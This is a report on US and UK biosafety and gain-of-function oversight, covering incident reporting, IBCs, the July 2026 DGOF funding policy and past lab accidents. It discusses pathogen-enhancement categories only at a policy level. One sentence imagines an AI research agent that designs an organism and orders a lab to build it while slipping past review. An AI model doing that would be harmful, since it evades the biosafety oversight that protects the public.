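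| Incident | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 | NIH, immediately | NIH, within 24 hours |
| Definite exposure at BSL-2 | NIH, immediately | NIH, within 24 hours if the person needs treatment specific to the agent; otherwise usually the IBC |
| Equipment failure at BSL-3 that might have released an agent, although the backup worked | NIH, within 30 days if significant | NIH, within 24 hours |
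| Research started without the required approval | NIH, within 30 days | NIH, within 24 hours |
| Small spill of a low-risk agent, with no breach of containment and a proper clean-up | NIH only if significant | Generally no report |

The draft is stricter about equipment failures and violations but more relaxed about some BSL-2 exposures. Animal bites, scratches and escapes at BSL-1 or BSL-2 would generally be reported only to the local committee, but an illness caught in the laboratory, or an escape that could endanger the community, would still be reported to NIH. Before the draft, a participant at one of NIH's meetings with campus safety staff suggested going further and letting IBCs decide which incidents were important enough to report, according to NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026).

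After an accident or violation, the institution usually investigates first. The University of Louisville's *Investigating and Reporting Potential Violation(s) of National Institutes of Health Guidelines*, for example, has the committee's chair, the BSO and the university's head of environmental health and safety choose another committee member within two business days. Together they contact the PI, investigate the reported violation and correct any problem they confirm.

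The public can currently request incident reports from NIH under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the draft, institutions would publish all their incident reports, including those they handled locally. NIH has drafted a form that asks for a timeline, any departure from the approved conditions, the root cause and the corrective action, with dates for any unfinished work. It names the PI but identifies everyone else only by job title. NIH would also have to respond to each report it receives and publish an annual summary, which could reveal problems that no single institution sees often enough to recognise.

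Institutions may be reluctant to report mistakes that embarrass them, especially if nobody was harmed. The draft therefore includes a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near-misses and procedural problems. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, provided the incident did not infect a worker or release anything into the environment. The centre would remove details that identify people or institutions before analysing the data.

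This protection may be narrower than it seems. An equipment failure at BSL-3 is a near-miss if the backup prevents a release, but the draft would still require the institution to report it to NIH within 24 hours and later publish an account. It would require the same for violations at any level. The confidential route would therefore be most useful for minor mishaps and for weaknesses that staff notice before they cause an incident. NIH's promise also binds only NIH, and the draft does not mention enforcement by other agencies.

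### Local review and the outside regulator

Local reviewers know the place and the people. A BSO who inspects the laboratory every few months may know that the airflow alarm is unreliable, or that two experienced technicians have just left, and neither fact would appear in the protocol. NIH relies on this knowledge even in its draft rules for federally reviewed research, which would let the local committee add precautions to those NIH requires. It also expects local knowledge when an institution hires an outside organisation to run its committee. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* explains that such a committee must show that it knows the investigators' training, the laboratory conditions and the operating procedures, and that it needs someone at the institution with authority to carry out its instructions.

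The obvious objection is that the institution is judging its own work. It appoints the committee, employs the BSO and benefits from the grants and discoveries the research produces. Recusal deals with a member's stake in a particular project, but every employee on the committee has some interest in the institution's success. One anonymous respondent to ABSA International's survey wanted a national online tool to set a minimum biosafety level, which would end "negotiation" between scientists and managers. The respondent also wanted an outside regulator to approve restarting work after a serious breach. These views are not ABSA's position, but they describe a real weakness. Section 5 considers how often local committees have failed.

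Other safety professionals want more local authority. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), which records comments from members of the American Society for Microbiology, includes a suggestion to give biosafety officers more autonomy instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments. Local authority has practical limits too. Participants from universities with small research programmes told NIH that they often struggle to staff a committee. An institution with few biologists may have nobody who both understands a project and is independent of it.

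In the UK, a regulator outside the institution has a larger role. The institution still assesses the risk and takes expert advice, but it must also notify the authorities of class 2 work and obtain consent for class 3 and 4 work, as described in Section 2. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, handles these notifications and inspects laboratories. The tuberculosis experiment would normally be in class 3, so a local committee's approval would not be enough to start it.

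A national regulator doesn't depend on the laboratory's grants and can compare proposals from across the country. But it knows less about daily practice than a good biosafety officer, and its review further delays the start of work. Britain requires this review for all class 3 and 4 work with genetically modified microorganisms. NIH's draft would require the agency's approval for a narrower group of projects, while a separate federal body reviews potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

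## How is dual-use and gain-of-function research reviewed?

The committee in Section 3 reviews the tuberculosis experiment to keep the bacteria inside the laboratory. But a laboratory can contain its work perfectly and still produce something that makes people less safe, such as a more contagious virus or a published method for making one. Physical containment can't stop people from using a published method, and it works for a virus only while every laboratory with a sample avoids accidents and theft.

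Some research therefore goes through another review to consider whether it should happen at all. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or products someone could also use to cause harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, such as making the glowing bacteria in Section 2, and the dispute is about work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The US government set up a separate review for dual-use research in 2012 and replaced its rules in July 2026.

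### The H5N1 experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, disclosed that they had made versions able to pass between mammals. They wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature, which would help governments decide how urgently to prepare.

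Both teams worked in high-containment laboratories, but critics feared that the viruses might still escape and that the papers would help someone make them to cause harm. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for stricter rules, still raises the second concern. In *Headwinds and harm*, he describes such viruses as the kind a biological weapons programme could develop.

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following March they supported publication of revised papers. The viruses already existed and the results were in manuscripts before the advisers made either recommendation, whereas a review before funding could have changed or stopped the experiments. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the researchers voluntarily paused their work during the controversy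 and resumed in January 2013.

### The rules from 2012 to 2025

The first federal policy came in March 2012, during the dispute. Akst's *Risky Research Review* reported that agencies had to review every study they funded, or proposed to fund, on any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A study counted as "dual use research of concern" if it also involved one of seven listed types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible, and posed a serious enough threat. The agency could then require a plan to reduce the risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government could classify the research or stop funding it if milder measures were inadequate. A companion policy in 2014 gave institutions much of the work of identifying and assessing these studies, and required them to set up an institutional review entity (IRE).

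A researcher could check the list of agents in a minute. It included H5N1 but not the tuberculosis bacterium or any coronavirus, although a coronavirus had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003.

A 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogens used criteria instead of a list, calling for federal review, before funding, of research likely to create or enhance a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, objected that requiring both properties left out other pathogens that could do great harm. Covid has a low fatality rate but spreads so easily that it devastated the world, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out in the *New York Times* when the government's advisers proposed a wider scope. Few projects reached the federal review, and in 2022 people argued publicly about whether a coronavirus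 experiment at Boston University should have gone through it (Section 5).

The White House's policy of May 2024 had two categories. The institution and the funding agency oversaw Category 1, which covered listed types of experiment on a much wider range of agents. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added a review by the federal department. "Enhanced pandemic potential" replaced the term "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described as somewhat vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he wanted the government to tell the public more about the risky projects.

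The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy. Experts quickly called the order's wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

NIH then paused 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so experts don't usually expect it to cause an explosive outbreak. Some other pauses puzzled scientists even more, because those projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with the viruses.

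### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The present rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defines by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

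1. making a biological agent's harmful consequences worse
2. disrupting the body's immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive measures, or escape detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
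7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Harm from information also counts, such as a publication that helps somebody build a weapon. Mirror organisms fall under the first outcome, according to a footnote. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some scientists fear they could threaten all living things.

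The seven outcomes closely match the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson traces most of them back to the 2004 Fink report. The main change is that the new policy drops the list of agents. A "biological agent" can now be any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and the definition also covers microbes that damage equipment.

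Under the 2012 policy, agencies usually tried to reduce a project's risk before they considered ending it. Now, no safety plan can make DGOF research eligible for federal money. The 1918 influenza virus shows the contrast with containment rules most clearly. NIH's Guidelines allow researchers to handle its genes at enhanced BSL-3, but the July policy counts recreating an extinct agent as one of the seven outcomes at any containment level.

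A second category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it after a federal review confirms that it isn't DGOF research.

| Research | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
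| Potential DGOF | Could potentially lead to a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | Possible after federal review |
| Purely computational | Involves no plan to make or modify a biological agent | Not prohibited, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved |

The first two rows differ mostly in how likely an outcome must be, and the policy gives no numbers. It defines an outcome as having "the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A "substantial risk" is presumably higher than that, but the policy doesn't define the phrase.

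Suppose the tuberculosis team wants to make its strain resistant to a common antibiotic to test a new drug on resistant bacteria. The project seeks the third outcome, so it meets the first condition of DGOF. The decision then depends only on whether the project is judged capable of seriously harming society. If it is, the government is barred from funding it. Otherwise, the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, because both definitions require that harm, and it goes through the ordinary funding process without special review.

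Another footnote complicates that judgement by calling for research's benefits to drug and vaccine development to be weighed against its possible harm to society. The PI could argue that testing a new tuberculosis drug provides such a benefit. But the policy's opening paragraphs describe DGOF as research whose risks always outweigh its benefits, so it is unclear how far a project's benefits can keep it out of the prohibited class.

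### From attestation to federal review

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research and attest to her answer in writing. A designated official at her institution certifies the application, and the institution attests that it has evaluated the project and that her answer is correct. The funding agency is supposed to look for projects that both the investigator and the institution have missed.

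If the PI thinks that her project may be in either class, she and the institution's IRE write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the PI and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to avoid DGOF research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted access to materials.

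The policy's definition of this plan appears to contain a mistake. It says the plan is not meant to show how DGOF or potential DGOF research could go ahead, but the applicant wants permission for potential DGOF research. The drafters may have meant that the applicant should use the plan to redesign the project until it is no longer even potentially dangerous. In that case, the middle category would be a step toward a safer experiment, and federal reviewers would have much less freedom to approve risky work they thought worthwhile.

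The papers then go to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal panel for all the funding agencies. It should send its recommendation to the agency within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can request an expedited review of at most 30 days if they judge that the work's benefits exceed its risks and the work either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

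The IRE resembles the biosafety committee in Section 3 but is less open to outsiders. It needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. An IBC must have at least two members from outside the institution, while the policy only encourages institutions to include local people on the IRE. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written in January under the older rules, formed its IRE from members of the IBC but left out the community members. Confidentiality is a plausible reason for a smaller group, since an IRE may read details that could help an attacker. But without outside members, people with a stake in the institution's grants may do the whole local review.

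The next stage of review, by the ITPRB, is supposed to be independent. In the translated *Science* report, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya promises that funding agencies will no longer judge their own work. Critics of the old arrangement had wanted this for years. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know argues in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, its account of released emails, that NIH's internal reviewers in 2016 relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks.

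The term "third-party" overstates the ITPRB's independence, however. The funding agencies will set it up together, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. It should be independent of the office that wants to fund a particular project, but it will still belong to the government that pays for the research. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law, so a later administration could not abolish it just by issuing a new policy.

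### Halting, audits and penalties

Once an approved project is funded, the IRE must check at least once a year that it is following its mitigation plan. Every other federally funded PI must keep checking whether her research has become potential DGOF. If it has, she should stop work, analyse the risks with the IRE and inform the agency. If the research may have become actual DGOF, she must stop immediately and notify the agency and her institution within 24 hours.

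This duty covers risks that prior approval can miss. Microbes evolve, so an experiment might make a virus more transmissible even if nobody designed it to. But the duty depends on the researcher noticing the change and being willing to stop her own project.

The ITPRB can also check the researchers who answered "no". It "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations annually". The policy sets no minimum, so the ITPRB could audit none and still comply. Random selection prevents a PI from making an audit less likely by wording her application carefully.

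A researcher or institution can lose current federal funding for a violation and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The institution may be held responsible for its researcher's violation. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, an analysis by lawyers, also warns of claims under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money by deception. The penalties can apply to a failure to recognise and report unanticipated DGOF research, as well as to deliberate false attestations.

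As in ordinary biosafety, the policy's requirements depend on federal funding. An institution that receives federal life-science money must screen all its life-science research and report privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF projects once a year. The policy does not prohibit those projects, and according to its first footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take a new law. The policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they seek federal money later.

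### Work done only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers design new forms of biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. However, it bars federal funding for all life-science research abroad, including computational research, that involves a "foreign entity of concern", a term that covers certain countries, institutions and individuals.

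There is a practical case for drawing the line here. A design can't infect anyone, many designs would fail in a living cell, and the same software can help develop vaccines. A rule against modelling dangerous properties could block much useful biology.

But a design is information, and the policy counts dangerous information among the harms that can make research DGOF. A researcher could produce a convincing design for a more dangerous virus without triggering the review, and somebody else could build it without federal money. Zimmer and Mueller reported in 2022 that the government's advisers were already discussing programs that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

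The White House plans to convene a group from several agencies to monitor the combination of biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. When an AI research agent designs an organism and orders a laboratory to make it, the exemption means that the rule could cover only one of those steps, even if the agent takes both in the same afternoon.

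### Lists against consequences

The policy describes itself as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The older rules also involved some judgment of risk, since the 2012 policy required a reviewer to decide whether a study of a listed agent might make it more dangerous. But that question arose only for agents on the list, so most biologists didn't have to consider it. Without the list, somebody has to compare every life-science project at a federally funded institution with the seven outcomes.

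The advantage is that a dangerous project can no longer escape review just because its organism isn't on a list. In 2012, work on an unlisted coronavirus or an organism that nobody had made yet would have escaped. Wain-Hobson, who calls the new policy excellent, praises this flexibility because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. He also wants the PI to be responsible first, because he thinks she understands her science better than a government official who is always catching up.

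Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, doubts that even the PI can know enough. She points out in the *Science* report that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict its result. Her objection would be strong against a rule that required certainty, but the policy requires only expert judgements of likelihood, and funders routinely make rough forecasts of this kind. The objection is harder to answer for unfamiliar organisms, which are the ones that lists miss, because experts may have no evidence for even a rough forecast.

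Supporters of tighter regulation are also worried about the new policy. Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 policy, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Fleetwood, writing in a partisan newsletter, complains in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition* that the government can still fund potential DGOF research at all. The new policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, since so much depends on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk" and "significant".

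The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which represents many of the affected scientists, supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are too broad and that the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down research in the policy's categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ABSA International has sent its members the policy with a summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, but does not appear to have taken a public position on the definitions.

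Better facilities would reduce accidents, but a well-trained team can still publish something dangerous, which was the problem H5N1 raised. Segal's argument therefore depends on the value of the research, and the two sides disagree about the facts. In an August newspaper commentary, the scientists Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff called gain-of-function knowledge essential to detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped produce a test, drug or vaccine. A convincing example would weaken the case for a complete ban, but it would not show that the benefit was worth the risk.

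The paused tuberculosis and antibody projects are the best available evidence that broad wording can restrict too much research. NIH paused them under the 2025 order, before the new definitions existed, but the policy keeps most of the order's language. The penalties could make the problem worse. A PI who wrongly answers "no" might lose five years of funding, while one who wrongly answers "yes" faces paperwork and months of delay. Cautious researchers will avoid the subject or send harmless projects to the ITPRB, leaving its reviewers less time for dangerous ones.

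Clearer criteria could help without bringing back a closed list. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposes that agencies define objective tests for DGOF (see Section 8). Agencies could also publish worked examples of projects that do and don't qualify. American law still uses lists in the separate federal programme for especially dangerous agents and toxins.

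### Whether the new system is running

The policy gives agencies 90 days to establish the ITPRB and 120 days to issue guidance. These deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026 if counted from the policy's date, or eight days later if counted from its release. Another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, which would extend that deadline to January 2027, but NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day figure.

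By late November 2026 there was no clear public sign that either the ITPRB or the agency guidance existed. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a 17 November newsletter without mentioning a working review body or any guidance, though a short summary could easily leave them out. The government may have made progress without announcing it, but the policy commits it to naming the ITPRB's members, and institutions would need to see the guidance to follow it.

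The delay matters most to researchers whose projects NIH has already paused. NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, a tuberculosis researcher who believes her project is harmless has no ITPRB to hear her case.

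## How well has biosafety review worked?

Nobody knows how many accidents biosafety review has prevented. Researchers have counted infections and escapes, federal auditors have examined how the government reviews the riskiest projects, and a few failures have left detailed records. Accident counts reflect training, equipment and luck as well as the quality of the approval, and some accidents happened in places no biosafety committee oversaw. The clearest success began in the late 1970s, when NIH started relaxing its rules for most genetic engineering as evidence came in that the work was safer than scientists had feared.

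### Infections and escapes

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched the medical literature and three incident databases. They found 94 reports describing 309 infections, eight of them fatal. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment, and in 12 of these it got outside the laboratory.

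RG2 agents caused 81% of the infections, RG3 agents 13% and RG4 agents 1%. Far more people handle RG2 agents, including students, and they may take less care with agents they consider mild, so these figures don't by themselves show that high containment works. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people work with each group. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved RG3 agents.

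Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish. Much of that figure comes from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. It infected 154 people, and the researchers attribute 150 of those cases to procedural errors. Without the 154 *Salmonella* infections, the share falls to about 41%. A single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones produced 109 of the *Salmonella* cases. An IBC would not normally have reviewed the work in those laboratories, because the NIH Guidelines do not cover unmodified bacteria.

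The escapes are even more uneven. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people. The next largest escape in the review, of the SARS virus from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, led to 11 cases, so an average across such events would mean very little.

Both counts are also too low. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years probably do not explain the whole increase. They also concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported, whereas only 13% of infections in the earlier review were without an identified cause.

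Canada offers a more direct check because it requires licensed laboratories to report exposures. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, described nine incidents over six years that led to infections. Blacksell and colleagues had found only three Canadian infections over almost 22 years. Most of the people in the 2022 study were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience cannot explain all of these accidents.

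Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The United States does for select agents, the especially dangerous agents and toxins on a federal list. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 modelling paper, cites 639 reports of possible releases to the CDC from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to these agents in 2010, which suggests roughly 1.5 reported infections a year for every 10,000 people with access. The estimate is crude because some of those people rarely touched the agents, and it depends on institutions obeying the reporting rule.

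NIH's incident files would be a better guide to the work IBCs approve, but NIH does not collect reports of most minor spills and does not yet publish an annual summary.

### Texas A&M and the missing report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that causes recurring fever, after helping to clean a chamber used to expose mice to airborne bacteria. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university had to report the infection to the CDC. It did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for the university's records. The group also learned that blood tests from three other workers suggested exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

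CDC inspectors then found further violations and suspended the university's select-agent research. Texas A&M paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

Doctors can treat brucellosis with antibiotics, and the researcher recovered. The larger problem was that the university controlled the evidence of its own failure. When an institution reports no accidents, a regulator who relies on its reports cannot tell whether it had none or kept quiet about them. In this case an outsider found the infection by requesting documents.

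Heavy penalties discourage concealment, but they can also make people afraid to admit smaller mistakes. *Trust, but Verify*, a 2025 paper on the oversight of risky research, recommends a national, non-punitive reporting system, much like the confidential one in NIH's draft. One reason it gives is that reports of near-misses would show which precautions work, whereas many rules now rest on the experience of particular laboratories.

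### Live anthrax at the CDC

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta were testing whether an instrument could identify dangerous bacteria quickly. Working at BSL-3, they treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. They saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours and sent samples to BSL-2 laboratories, where people handled them without the precautions that live anthrax requires. About a week later, somebody noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator.

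Dozens of employees might have inhaled spores, and the CDC offered them antibiotics. None became ill. Blacksell and colleagues list the incident as a procedural error with no infections.

The CDC's own investigators found that the team had no written study plan approved by senior staff. Nobody had shown that the acid treatment reliably killed anthrax spores, and the team had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough. The CDC helps write the country's biosafety manual, so a lack of equipment or general expertise does not explain these failures well.

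The staff had chosen a suitable containment level for live anthrax, but they then moved the material to a lower level on weak evidence that it was dead. A reviewer could have prevented this with little effort by asking for proof that the method of killing it worked. The case supports reviewing the steps of an experiment as well as its starting material, although one incident can't show how often reviewers would catch such a mistake.

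### A hybrid coronavirus in Boston

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper online about a hybrid Covid virus they had made. They put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto a strain from early in the pandemic. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice from a line that is unusually vulnerable to Covid. Omicron itself killed none, while the early strain killed all the mice that received it.

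The university's IBC and Boston's public health commission had approved the experiment, and the researchers worked at BSL-3. But an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind, said that the team should have told the institute about its plans. The paper acknowledged NIAID grants. The university replied that it had no duty to notify NIAID because it had paid for the experiment itself and the federal money had supported only tools and equipment.

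The two sides also disagreed about which parent strain to compare the hybrid with. The university pointed out that the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain. Critics replied that it was deadlier than Omicron and might share Omicron's ability to evade immunity. Both descriptions fit the mouse results, so whether the team had "enhanced" a pathogen depended on the choice of baseline.

The local reviewers judged whether the laboratory could contain the virus, as the rules required, and the virus did not escape. The 2017 framework made federal reviewers responsible for judging whether anyone should make the virus at all. Those reviewers saw only the projects that a funding agency referred to them, and an agency could not refer an experiment it did not know about.

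### Surveys of the committees

Earlier, in 2004, the Sunshine Project tried to measure how well IBCs worked by asking several hundred committees for their meeting minutes. Many could not or would not provide useful records, and some had not met at all. The group had a strong political motive, and a poor reply does not prove that nobody reviewed the experiments. But minutes were the main evidence of review that an outsider could obtain, and NIH already required committees to provide them on request.

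*A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that outside services administered 35% of NIH-registered committees in 2019 and 60% in 2021. Most of the growth came from small clinics that joined gene therapy trials and had no committee of their own. A 2000s survey of university committees is therefore a poor guide to committees run by outside services.

More recent surveys rely on what safety staff think of their own institutions. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a 2024 study of how American institutions review dual-use research, public and non-profit institutions were more likely than companies to review experiments that the policy did not cover. Respondents with larger safety teams described their systems for reporting violations as more effective. It is plausible that these systems do work better, but larger teams may also be more confident, and the researchers did not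 check the answers against records of violations.

ABSA International surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026 and published some of their anonymous comments. Several respondents wanted IBCs to have the same standing as the committees that review research on people and animals. Another said that colleagues almost always answered for themselves rather than for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders were not engaged. A comment about "*wildly* different interpretations" of laboratory safety received nine likes from other participants. These are useful complaints from people who know the system, but they don't show how common the problems are.

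None of these surveys measures how often committees approve experiments they should have stopped or changed. Researchers could estimate this by sending the same test protocols, some with deliberate flaws, to many committees and comparing their decisions.

### Four projects in eight years

By July 2025, the federal health department's review group for the 2017 framework had reviewed four projects, all from NIAID. The table is based on *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the office that coordinated the reviews.

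| Referred | Project | Reviewers' decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses between mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the funds in 2019 |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work |
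| 2024 | Details not public | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | No funding |

The reviewers changed or blocked something in every case, so they did not approve proposals automatically. But the official accounts of the 2019 project conflict. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *High-Risk Research* (2023) that the reviewers had found the project acceptable with extra safeguards. According to NIH, the researchers then switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the reviewers rejected the risky work or the applicants withdrew it.

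The small caseload does not by itself prove that agencies missed projects. In GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH officials said the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the dual-use list. Most work with a dangerous agent, however, does not make it more dangerous. A closer comparison is the 2014 funding pause, which covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. NIH identified 21 projects containing such experiments, five times as many as the framework reviewed in eight years, but the framework used a narrower definition and exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

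GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that the framework did not clearly define which research agencies had to refer. The rule covered research they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but the framework did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed the test was subjective. NIH officials called it clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

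The auditors also could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise, because the department kept their identities and qualifications secret. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the concern but recommended publishing the group's qualifications and methods without naming anyone. According to GAO, the department had not carried out the 2023 recommendations by December 2025.

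### How NIH loosened its rules

The first NIH Guidelines, issued in 1976, were strict, as the scientists at Asilomar had intended. They prohibited some experiments and required special containment for others that students now do in class. Researchers then began to test whether the dangers that had prompted the rules were real.

One fear was that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most genetic engineers used, would settle in a worker's gut and carry foreign genes into the community. Volunteers swallowed large numbers of the bacteria, which usually disappeared within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider this and other evidence. They concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic.

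NIH scientists tested another fear by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice at tiny doses, into K-12. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory in case the bacteria proved dangerous. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them almost never became infected. The experiment was persuasive because the mice could easily have become infected, and the scientists had chosen a virus whose effects they would notice.

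NIH issued the first major revision of its Guidelines in December 1978. The revision lowered the containment required for many experiments, exempted others and gave local committees more authority. In the early 1980s NIH moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest containment level or exempted it, and replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review. The lenient sections of today's Guidelines, III-E and III-F, come from these changes.

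The evidence mostly concerned one weakened strain, so it did not justify relaxing every rule, and NIH kept stricter ones for experiments that modified dangerous pathogens. Some critics also objected that the Falmouth group had concentrated on epidemics and paid less attention to illness among laboratory workers. Scientists' impatience to get on with their research probably influenced the pace of the changes too. But nobody has traced an epidemic to engineered K-12 in the decades since, though laboratories all over the world have used it.

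It helped that the rules were agency guidelines rather than a statute, because NIH could revise them without waiting for new legislation. Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in the 1970s but passed none, partly because the Guidelines were working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. NIH could also have tightened the rules this way if the mice in the polyoma experiments had fallen ill.

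### The burden of review

Good national figures on how much time and money biosafety review takes are scarce. A protocol's wait depends heavily on the committee's calendar, and some researchers make it worse by starting late. One respondent to the ABSA International survey wanted researchers to learn of their duties early in the grant process, not when the institution is about to sign the agreement.

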